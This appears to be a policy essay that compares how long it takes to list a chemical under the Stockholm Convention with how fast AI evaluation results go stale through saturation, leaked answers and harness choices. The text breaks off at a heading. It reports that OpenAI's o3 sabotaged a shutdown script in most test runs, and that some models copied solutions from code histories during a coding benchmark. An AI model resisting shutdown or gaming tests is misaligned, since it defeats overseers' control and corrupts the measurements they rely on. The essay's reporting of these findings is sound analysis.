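# Treaty Listing Timelines and the Short Life of AI Evaluation Evidence

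## What a treaty listing is and what an AI evaluation shows

Many international treaties control things by listing them, which means adding them to an annex or schedule of items that the treaty's controls apply to. The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, a 2001 treaty on long-lived toxic chemicals such as DDT, restricts the chemicals listed in its annexes. The United Nations drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 have schedules of narcotic and psychotropic substances, and CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, has appendices of animals and plants. A new drug or pesticide, however harmful, usually stays outside the controls until the parties (the states that have joined the treaty) list it.

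A treaty on advanced AI could work the same way. Its parties would list dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks without human help, and the controls would follow from the list. The evidence for each listing would be test results. Expert review of a chemical often takes years, but AI test results can go out of date within months.

### Why treaties keep their technical detail in annexes

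Treaties are hard to change. Under the ordinary law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, usually by ratification, which often requires a vote in parliament. An amendment to the main text of the Stockholm Convention takes effect only once three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then only for those that have. The convention has well over a hundred parties, so this can take a very long time.

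Parties can change a treaty's annexes faster than its main text, because a government that does not object is taken to consent. When the parties to CITES vote by a two-thirds majority to add a species to one of the two main appendices, the change binds every party 90 days after the meeting, except those that enter a reservation. Annexes also let diplomats negotiate the treaty's aims, the parties' duties and the listing criteria once, and leave experts to apply the criteria to cases the negotiators could not foresee. The Stockholm Convention started with twelve chemicals, and its parties have since added more than twenty without reopening the treaty.

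The path to a listing is much the same from one treaty to the next, though the bodies have different names. A party submits a proposal with a dossier of evidence (under the drug conventions, the World Health Organization can do so too). A review committee of experts compares the dossier with the treaty's criteria and makes a recommendation. The Stockholm Convention has several rounds of this review. The conference of the parties (COP), the periodic meeting of the member states, then decides. An approved change becomes binding only on its entry into force, which can be months or years after the vote. Each state then has to apply the new rule at home, which may require a new law.

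Evidence enters the treaty listing process near the start and the controls take effect at the end, so a finding has to remain valid throughout. The parties also have to agree on exactly what they are listing. This is easy for a chemical because, unlike an AI capability, it has a molecular structure and a registry number, and a customs laboratory in any country can check a sample against them.

### How testers produce an AI result

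The simplest kind of AI test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical benchmark might have five hundred programming problems, each with an automatic check on whether the submitted code works. The result is a percentage, used mainly to rank models against each other.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Testers may use a benchmark for part of the evaluation. They may also test whether the system can break into a simulated company network. Or they may ask two groups of untrained volunteers to attempt the same laboratory procedure, one with the AI's help and the other with only a search engine, and measure how much better the first group does.

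A capability threshold links an evaluation's findings to a decision. It describes, usually in words, a level of ability that should trigger some action. For example, if a model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a known biological weapon, its developer must tighten security or hold back the release. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised in the Frontier Safety Commitments to set their own thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable. No single test measures a threshold like the one about weapons, so testers gather several results and somebody has to judge whether the model has crossed it. In a treaty that worked by listing, the threshold would be the entry in the annex and the test results would be the dossier.

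To produce an evaluation result, testers pick a particular version of a model and decide whether its safety filters stay on. They choose the tasks, write the prompts, connect tools such as a web browser or a program for running code, and limit the time, computing power and number of attempts. Then they run the tasks, grade the answers and report a number. The prompts, tools, software and effort they use to draw out what the model can do are called elicitation, and weak elicitation understates the model's ability.

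These choices can change the score a lot. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 30% of its attempts. Testers who allow one attempt per run will report a 30% success rate. Testers who allow ten, and count the run as a success if any attempt works, will report about 97%, because the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one if the first failure sets off an alarm. Scores also vary by chance. A model that solves 30 of 50 tasks scores 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%.

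The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the number of attempts. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would let a script shut them down. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) describe the experiment in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, in a part that they disclose was largely written by the AI model Claude. A review committee that wanted to know whether o3 resists shutdown would have to ask which instructions it was given, because the results differ so much between the two prompts.

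A complete statement of an evaluation result gives the model version, the tools and prompts used, the tasks, the score and the date. The date matters because companies update models, sometimes without changing the product name, and because testers find better ways to elicit a model's abilities over time.

Chemical evidence also depends on test conditions. A pesticide's measured half-life in soil (the time in which half of it breaks down) varies with temperature, moisture and soil type, and laboratories disagree about the figures. But a chemical's persistence in soil is the same ten years later, so any laboratory that doubts an old half-life can obtain the same molecule and measure again. An AI system may be gone within a year of being tested. When a company runs a model on its own computers, outsiders can repeat an old test only for as long as the company keeps that version available. Models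 that anyone can download are an exception, since copies of them last.

Access to a model can also end for reasons unrelated to its age. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Dodge and Hochberg, a letter from the US Commerce Department led the company in June to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public release.

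A committee that recommends an AI listing needs to know about the systems that will be in use when the listing takes effect, and nobody has tested those yet. A chemical that reaches customs is the same molecule the committee reviewed, but the AI systems in use by then may be several generations newer than the ones evaluated. The committee therefore has to judge which findings about the old systems still hold for the new ones.

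### Where international talks stand in December 2026

No treaty in force lists AI capabilities. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law but has no annex of capabilities. The talks of autumn 2026 were mostly about dialogue, incident warnings and common testing methods, not about listing capabilities.

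The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after a summit in Washington in late September. According to the White House fact sheet reproduced in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, and were to hold the next exchange by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American version with the Chinese government's, which has the same substance but calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a press release, but the two governments would have to settle it in a treaty annex, where the name decides what the controls cover.

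The US and China have modest aims for their dialogue on AI. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned greater cooperation on AI, but the US had not yet published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared, so the point about military decisions rests on Bessent's description. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two powers to discuss comprehensive governance of AI. One of them, the China specialist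 Paul Triolo, pointed out that even an incident channel would need domestic rules that oblige companies to report serious incidents and an agreed threshold for telling the other side, neither of which exists yet. Such a channel is a much smaller matter than a list of capabilities.

The Paris Call of 9 November deals more directly with evidence. President Macron of France gathered about fifty participants, most of them by video, and the meeting ended with a declaration. In the official text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones), with tools and methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the evaluations are to focus on cyberattacks, on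 nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control over AI systems. It adds that signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, and that developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their models.

A review committee would want to draw on roughly that kind of repository, and the wording about keeping pace shows that the drafters considered how tests age. But Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable and no sanctions, so it is unclear how often a result would have to be renewed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and that CeSIA, a French AI-safety group, thinks the declaration lacks teeth. Only six states had signed when Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء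 الاصطناعي* came out: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Neither the United States nor China is on that list, although Bessent took part in the meeting. Britain and Japan also attended but are not on the list, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The Call remains open to others.

Switzerland plans to host the next international AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The earlier summits, starting at Bletchley Park in 2023, produced declarations and voluntary commitments but no treaty.

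Authors disagree about whether there should be an AI treaty at all. Some want a binding agreement and have drafted proposals for one. Others, including Dodge and Hochberg, who write on security policy and technology, think AI arms control would be a mistake.

Part of their case is that China would sign a treaty and then cheat while American companies obeyed the law. A listing procedure could not prevent this, however recent its evidence. If anything could, it would be verification, which they also consider nearly impossible because AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector checking inventories would see no change.

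The objection has force, but civilian use alone does not rule out listing. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use in bulk to make plastics, and inspectors visit plants that produce it. Inspectors of AI, unlike inspectors of chemical plants, would have no substance to weigh. A treaty that listed capabilities would have to rely on repeated tests of models instead, so it would depend even more on how long each test result stays valid.

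## How a chemical is listed under the Stockholm Convention, and how long it takes

The longer a listing takes, the longer an AI test result would have to stay valid. The Stockholm Convention is a good measure of listing time because its parties have been adding chemicals since 2009 and the dates of nearly every step are public. The fastest cases have taken about four years from the committee's first examination of a chemical to the day the controls bind most countries, and one took twelve years.

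### From a proposal to a vote

Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a chemical by sending a dossier to the secretariat, the convention's permanent staff. The secretariat checks that the dossier is complete and passes it to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, a group of 31 experts nominated by governments from the five UN regions. The committee meets once a year, usually in September or October.

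The committee first screens the proposal against Annex D, which covers four properties. A chemical counts as persistent if its half-life is more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment. It counts as accumulating in living things if its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. It counts as travelling long distances if, for example, its half-life in air is more than two days, or if monitoring finds worrying amounts far from any source. There must also be evidence that it can harm people or the environment. The committee can accept other kinds of evidence, since Article 8 requires it to apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way". If the committee is not satisfied, it sets the proposal aside, though the party that proposed the chemical can resubmit the proposal and eventually appeal to the conference.

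When a chemical passes screening, the committee invites parties and observers to send information about it. The observers include industry associations, campaign groups and states outside the treaty, such as the United States. Between meetings, a working group drafts a risk profile under Annex E and circulates it for comment. At its next yearly meeting, the committee decides whether the chemical's long-range spread through the environment is likely to cause harm serious enough to warrant global action.

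If the committee decides that it is, it asks for information again, this time under Annex F, and the working group drafts a risk management evaluation. The evaluation covers who uses the chemical, what could replace it, what a ban would cost and what to do with the waste. The committee then recommends whether the conference should list the chemical, and in which annex. Annex A is for chemicals to eliminate, Annex B for chemicals to restrict, and Annex C for unintentional by-products. The committee can also recommend exemptions, which let named uses continue for a limited time.

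The conference of the parties, which meets every two years, decides whether to list a chemical. It has listed all 22 chemicals that the committee has recommended so far, according to *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. In practice, then, the committee settles whether the parties will list a chemical, and the conference argues about the terms.

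Article 8 has no deadline for any of these stages. Its only time limit applies when the committee has rejected a chemical at the risk profile stage and the conference asks it to gather more information, for "a period not to exceed one year". The other deadlines are in the articles on amendments. The secretariat must send parties the text of a proposed listing "at least six months before the meeting at which it is proposed for adoption".

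### From the vote to a binding rule

A party that cannot accept a listing must notify the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, "within one year from the date of communication by the depositary". After that year, the listing binds every party that sent no notice, except those that declared on joining that no change to the annexes would bind them until they ratified it. For these states, a listing takes effect "on the ninetieth day after the date of deposit" of the ratification, and they have no deadline to ratify. India is one of them. In October 2020, its cabinet approved the ratification of seven additions, several of which the conference had adopted in 2009.

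The one-year period starts when the UN sends out the adopted text, which can be months after the vote. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) gives the dates on which six rounds of amendments entered into force. The additions adopted in May 2009 entered into force on 26 August 2010, and those adopted in spring 2017 on 18 December 2018. Across the six rounds, amendments entered into force 15 to 20 months after the vote. The treaty's one-year period accounts for twelve of those months, so the UN took roughly four to seven months to send out the text each time.

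### The shortest possible path

The committee takes three decisions on each chemical, and each needs its own meeting, because Article 8 requires a call for information after the screening and another after the risk profile. The committee meets once a year, so the three meetings span two years. The conference normally meets in the spring of odd-numbered years, about seven months after the committee's autumn meeting, and the listing becomes binding about 18 months later. The process therefore takes about 49 months from screening to a binding rule (24 + 7 + 18), and a party needs some months before the screening to prepare its proposal.

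For example, two flame retardants reached the committee in September 2026. Norway proposed DBDPE and the European Union proposed TBPH, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. If both passed the screening, the committee can adopt their risk profiles in autumn 2027 and recommend listing the chemicals in autumn 2028. The conference could then vote in spring 2029, and the controls would bind most parties towards the end of 2030.

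The six months' notice leaves little time for the last step. The Rotterdam Convention, the sister treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, holds its next conference in Panama City from 19 to 30 April 2027, according to Down To Earth's *Global chemical review committee adopts guidance on insecticide methyl parathion* (2026), and the Stockholm parties usually meet alongside. The committee closed its 2026 meeting on 25 September, so for a vote at an April conference, the secretariat would have had less than four weeks to turn a recommendation into an amendment and send it out.

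Only a chemical that passes screening in an even-numbered year can be listed this fast. One that passes in an odd-numbered year is recommended for listing in the autumn of an odd-numbered year, just after a conference, and waits about 19 months for the next one. Its review could therefore take a year longer without delaying the listing.

Missing one committee meeting either delays the vote on a chemical by two years or doesn't delay it at all. If the committee was on course to recommend the chemical just before a conference, a one-year delay pushes the vote to the following conference. If the recommendation was due with a year to spare, the vote still takes place at the same conference.

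A one-year delay in reviewing the insecticide chlorpyrifos did not change which conference would consider it. It passed the screening in January 2022, and that September the committee put off its risk profile because some members had doubts about how severe the harm was. The committee adopted the profile in October 2023 and recommended a listing in September 2024, in time for the 2025 conference. Without the deferral, the recommendation would have come in October 2023 and gone to the same conference.

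The insecticide methoxychlor is close to a control case for another deferral, that of the flame retardant Dechlorane Plus. The committee screened both chemicals at the same meeting in 2019. In January 2021 it adopted the risk profile for methoxychlor but deferred the one for Dechlorane Plus, as the POPs Review Committee's *Dechlorane Plus draft risk management evaluation* records. The committee recommended listing methoxychlor first, in January 2022, but the next conference opened that June, too soon for the required six months' notice. The parties listed both chemicals at the same conference in May 2023.

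### Six chemicals from screening to binding rule

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin has summarised each of the committee's meetings, so readers can follow individual chemicals from meeting to meeting. Endosulfan is an insecticide. Chlorinated paraffins, which come in short-chain (SCCP) and medium-chain (MCCP) versions, are oily mixtures that manufacturers use in metalworking and to soften plastics. PFHxS is a fluorinated chemical from firefighting foams and stain-proof fabrics. UV-328 protects plastics from sunlight.

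| Chemical | Passed screening | Risk profile adopted | Recommended | Listed | Binding on most parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCCPs | Nov 2006 | Oct 2015 | Sept 2016 | May 2017 | Dec 2018 |
| Endosulfan | Oct 2008 | Oct 2009 | Oct 2010 | Apr 2011 | Oct 2012 |
| PFHxS | Oct 2017 | Sept 2018 | Oct 2019 | June 2022 | Nov 2023 |
| Dechlorane Plus | Oct 2019 | Jan 2022 | Sept 2022 | May 2023 | Feb 2025 |
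| UV-328 | Jan 2021 | Jan 2022 | Sept 2022 | May 2023 | Feb 2025 |
| MCCPs | Jan 2022 | Sept 2022 | Sept 2024 | May 2025 | about the end of 2026 (estimate) |

Endosulfan took 48 months and UV-328 took 49, which matches the minimum worked out above. The next table divides each chemical's time into months in committee, months waiting for a conference and months after the vote.

| Chemical | In committee | Committee time beyond two years, and the reason | Waiting for the conference | From vote to binding rule | Total |
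|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCCPs | 118 | 94, disagreement over the evidence | 8 | 19 | 145 |
| Endosulfan | 24 | none | 6 | 18 | 48 |
| PFHxS | 24 | none | 32 | 17 | 73 |
| Dechlorane Plus | 35 | 11, disagreement over the evidence | 8 | 21 | 64 |
| UV-328 | 20 | none | 8 | 21 | 49 |
| MCCPs | 32 | 8, more data on what to list | 8 | about 19 | about 59 |

Entry into force varies least in length of all the stages, taking about a year and a half whatever the chemical. In the two fastest cases, that was around two fifths of the total time. No new evidence about the chemical is needed during this stage. Governments use the time to write national rules, and companies use it to look for substitutes.

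The meeting calendar delayed PFHxS the most. The committee completed its review in the minimum time, at its 13th, 14th and 15th meetings, according to a European Parliament document on the EU's own rules. But it finished in an odd-numbered year, so the chemical already faced a wait until 2021. The pandemic then pushed the conference to June 2022, a year's delay according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022). In total, the finished recommendation waited 32 months for a meeting.

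The pandemic shortened the committee's review of UV-328. It delayed two autumn meetings, each until the following January, but the 2022 meeting took place in September as usual, so three meetings fell within 20 months.

Disagreement can delay a listing far more than the committee's meeting schedule does. The committee agreed in 2006 to draft a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins but did not adopt one until 2015. The chemicals kept returning to the agenda because members could not agree on whether the amounts found in remote regions were enough to cause harm.

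But disagreement need not slow the process. Members disagreed about endosulfan at every stage, but the committee settled each stage by majority vote, and endosulfan went through as fast as a chemical can. The committee has to try for consensus first, but if that fails, its rules allow a two-thirds majority to decide.

The time spent on data is harder to isolate, because members collect data and draft documents between meetings that would be a year apart anyway. Some of that time goes to laboratory work that can't be sped up. Tom Harner, who co-chairs the group that coordinates the convention's global monitoring, told the committee in 2025 that analysing the baseline samples for chlorinated paraffins had taken a year.

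Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins also needed an extra round because the committee had trouble defining them. The group covers molecules with 14 to 17 carbon atoms and at least 45% chlorine by weight, which appear in many commercial mixtures under different names. An aerospace trade body counted 82 registry numbers that might be relevant. In October 2023 the committee asked for more work on the chemical identity, and it recommended a listing a year later. The extra year did not delay the vote, because the next conference was not until 2025. Many of the chemicals that now reach the committee are large families like this one, and the committee has to define exactly what each listing covers.

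### How the committee treats thin evidence

In October 2025 the committee had only one risk profile to decide on, covering brominated dioxins and furans and mixed versions that contain both bromine and chlorine. These chemicals form unintentionally when people burn waste or recycle plastics that contain brominated flame retardants. The purely chlorinated versions were among the convention's original twelve chemicals. Switzerland had proposed adding the group to Annex C, according to the UK government, and the proposal passed screening in September 2024.

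Up to 4,200 compounds of this kind are theoretically possible, and researchers have data on only some of them. Laboratories lacked reference standards to measure them against, and there is little commercial reason to study them because nobody sells them. The drafters filled the gaps by read-across, which means inferring the toxicity of an untested compound from a similar tested one. They relied on the chlorinated dioxins, which bind to the same receptor in the body. They judged that compounds with four to eight chlorine or bromine atoms clearly met the persistence criteria, that those with two or three probably did, and that those with one probably did not.

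Most members thought this was enough. Three objected: Amit Raj of India, Xuezhi Xiao of China and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives. Xiao thought the evidence was too weak, and pointed to the lack of studies on cancer in people and the need to rule out local sources, though he said he did not deny that the compounds travelled far or did harm. He and Raj also wanted an estimate of the risk from the amounts that reach remote places.

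Long-serving members replied that this kind of proof was nearly impossible to get, and one member could remember only one earlier chemical for which it existed. The committee normally judges separately whether a chemical lasts, builds up in living things, travels far and is toxic. If all four are true, the committee infers that the chemical will do harm far from where people released it.

Under Article 8 of the convention, once the committee judges that a chemical is likely to cause significant harm through long-range transport, "Lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding." But the committee must still find the harm likely, and the convention does not specify how much evidence that takes, so both camps could accept the rule and still disagree. Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia asked the objectors for evidence that the criteria were not met, while Xiao said the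 burden of proof lay with those who wanted to move forward. Earlier in the week he had said that members should use the rule "prudently".

The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, proposed as a compromise that the committee adopt the profile, collect more information on the disputed points, and amend the profile later if necessary. Fifteen members spoke in favour. Raj asked what would happen if the committee adopted an incomplete profile and no more information came. Xiao opposed any vote and said the committee usually deferred decisions when it lacked consensus. Raj cited the deferral on chlorpyrifos as a precedent, which was a fair point about procedure, although that deferral had no adverse consequences.

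The committee put off its decision for a year, and the chair did not call a vote. Thirty members attended, so the profile would have needed twenty votes if all of them had voted. Only fifteen had spoken for adoption, and nobody knows how the silent members would have voted, so it is not certain that the profile would have passed.

Also on the last day, Raj quoted passages from studies stating that little was known about the compounds. The studies were not in the draft, and he had not raised them in the smaller group that negotiated the text. Dawson ruled that members could not discuss studies they had not reviewed. The rule is sensible because members cannot check a paper in an afternoon, but it means evidence introduced late in a meeting has to wait for the next one.

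Accounts of the meeting differ on how much the members agreed. The convention's secretariat said in its press release, *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (BRS Secretariat, 2025), that the experts agreed the compounds met all the criteria for persistent organic pollutants. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the negotiating group could not agree on long-range transport or on harm to human health, though one of the drafters, Andreas Buser of Switzerland, maintained that only one member disputed anything, and only on human health. Even if the human evidence fell short, that should not have been decisive, because harm to the environment alone is enough under the convention, as Timo Seppälä of Finland pointed out and the chair confirmed.

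Some participants worried that the committee's request for more information on the link between long-range transport and harm to people could suggest that later chemicals would now need such proof.

This time the deferral pushed the earliest vote on the dioxins from 2027 to 2029. The committee had been on course to recommend them in September 2026, just in time for the 2027 conference, which will now be the first since 2009 with no new chemicals to add. IPEN, an international network of campaign groups on toxic chemicals, called the delay "extremely disappointing".

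A revised draft was ready in a few months. The POPs Review Committee's *Polybrominated dibenzo-p-dioxins and dibenzofurans and mixed polybrominated/chlorinated dibenzo-p-dioxins and dibenzofurans* (2026), dated February, was already the second version. The decision then had to wait for the meeting of 21 to 25 September 2026. In late November the Stockholm Convention page for that meeting still showed the agenda and advertised a briefing on the outcomes, but did not report a decision. Whether or not the committee adopted the profile, the earliest possible listing is at the 2029 conference. If it adopted the profile in September, it can recommend a listing in autumn 2027, a year and a half before that conference. If it deferred again, it can adopt the profile in 2027 and recommend a listing in 2028, which is still in time because missing one conference left a spare year in the schedule.

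### Evidence that went out of date anyway

A chemical's hazard data stay valid for a long time, but a listing also depends on evidence about who uses the chemical and whether they can do without it. The committee collects this evidence once, at the Annex F stage. The evidence can be incomplete when collected, and it can become outdated as companies learn more about their own products.

At the spring 2025 conference, the parties listed the three chemicals that the committee had recommended (medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, chlorpyrifos and a group of long-chain fluorinated acids) but added exemptions that it had not recommended. Some were for uses that the committee had already considered and thought did not need an exemption. Others were for uses that it had not known about. For example, parties presented new information that medium-chain chlorinated paraffins had uses in defence.

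The same conference reopened the listing of UV-328, which had been binding for barely two months, to allow the chemical's use in aerospace sealants. The committee had finished its review in September 2022, so its information on who needed the chemical was more than two and a half years old. Some members feared that reopening the listing would set a precedent. One long-serving member wondered whether the committee had made mistakes on other chemicals too, because "we just didn't have the information from users". Makers of semiconductors and medical devices had recently learned that Dechlorane Plus was in their supply chains.

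The information is hard to get because most companies buy parts and do not know what is in them. A car can have 9,000 components. Many suppliers do not disclose a chemical until the law requires it. Xiao observed that data are easier to collect after a listing than before, but the committee needs the data before the parties list a chemical. An official from Ireland said the semiconductor industry had known about the reviews of UV-328 and Dechlorane Plus but learned only late, from a supplier outside the EU, that it used the two chemicals.

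IPEN said that many of the late exemptions had no justification and that parties had added them "just in case". South Africa's observer thought the conference had undone the committee's work. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon welcomed the conference's flexibility and said that in 2024 the committee had ignored evidence for some exemptions. An American observer pointed out that the convention does not require parties to justify a request for an exemption.

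The aerospace trade body wanted a longer review, saying the Annex F stage was too short because companies first report many uses and then cut the number down as they talk to their suppliers. Seppälä and a Canadian observer favoured giving some chemicals two years at that stage. This could well produce better evidence, but it would add a year in committee, and for a chemical on the fast track that means two years before the vote.

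## How AI tests wear out: saturation, leaked answers and faulty questions

A chemicals committee can use extra time to find out who needs a substance, but the tests behind an AI capabilities committee's dossier can stop working while the committee deliberates. Models can improve until they all score near the maximum, the answers can end up in training data, and reviewers can discover that many of the questions are faulty. All three happened to leading benchmarks in 2026.

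### When models reach the top of the scale

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that testers can no longer use it to rank them. Designers choose problems that current models mostly fail, so scores on a new benchmark start low. The problems stay the same while companies release better models, so scores rise toward the maximum.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025. The test had 50 research-level mathematics problems, two of them public, and the best models at the time solved about 5%. Manifold's prediction-market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 6.25% for the day of the announcement, or three of the 48 private problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced its new flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra* and reported a score of 97.6%, or 40 of 41 private problems.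 Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 100% in a run that began on 29 September, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which takes the figure from Epoch's data files.

Epoch changed the test while scores were rising. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each problem, because they were increasingly running out. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records this change, along with faults in two problems that led Epoch to adjust several scores in January 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch released a second version on 12 June 2026 after correcting 12 of the 50 problems and removing seven. Part of the rise from 5% therefore comes from a larger token budget and better questions. But the saturation is real, since a model that solves 40 of 41 problems on the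 corrected test has only one left.

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI benchmarks are puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has fixed puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, has small games whose rules the player has to work out. Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

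| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Score of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Months between | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% | 14 | larger token budget; 19 of 50 problems corrected or removed |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | a few per cent | 95.0% | 17 | OpenAI ran the latest test itself |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% | 5 | ARC Prize added a second version of the test software |

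The two scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model on the same games. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much effort its settings allowed, and at least 96.7% at every setting with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore saturated with the Provider Adapter harness but not with the Standard one.

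OpenAI had already pointed to the harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

A harness can also make a model look better than it is. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness written by people for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The features that raised Astra's score are general, and OpenAI says they do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, so this objection applies less to the 99.9%.

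Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in just over five months. That is shorter than the Stockholm Convention's six-month notice period, so a test could be new when notice is given and saturated before the vote.

The new tests that replace old ones are harder to build. In a May 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Epoch's Greg Burnham argued that designers now have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who are still better than the models. Epoch's next mathematics benchmark gives up the last of these. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

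Companies also change which tests they report. OpenAI's September results for Astra include version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from a company that ranks models, and version 1.1 of FrontierCode, a coding test. OpenAI's charts for the November launch of GPT-6.2 used versions 5.0.1 and 2.0 of these tests, according to the list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That list includes neither FrontierMath nor ARC-AGI.

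### When the answers leak

Companies train models on huge amounts of public text and code. If a benchmark's questions come from public material, the answers may be in a model's training data, and the model's score would then partly measure memory. Researchers call this contamination.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug in open-source software, and a model passes if its fix satisfies automatic tests. The original human fixes and the discussions around them are public. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that every frontier model OpenAI had checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems.

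OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about coding problems and see how much they had memorized: OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the problem and its solution, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A second model checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change, the file it belonged to and a programmer's comment beside it. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a problem's identification number, produced the new code and its exact line numbers.

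Leaks also show up in the problems models solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the automatic tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a correct guess about which software release had introduced the setting.

Some answers leak during the test itself. SWE-Bench Pro, a later coding benchmark from Scale AI, also uses real software projects, and some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its rankings for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

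Designers can keep the questions private, but a developer may still have access to some of them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and holds 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the two groups to check for a leak. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI held and 55% of those it did not, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI held and 42% of the others. Epoch did not consider either difference statistically significant. With so few Tier 4 problems in each group, the check would catch a large leak but could miss a small one.

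### When the questions are wrong

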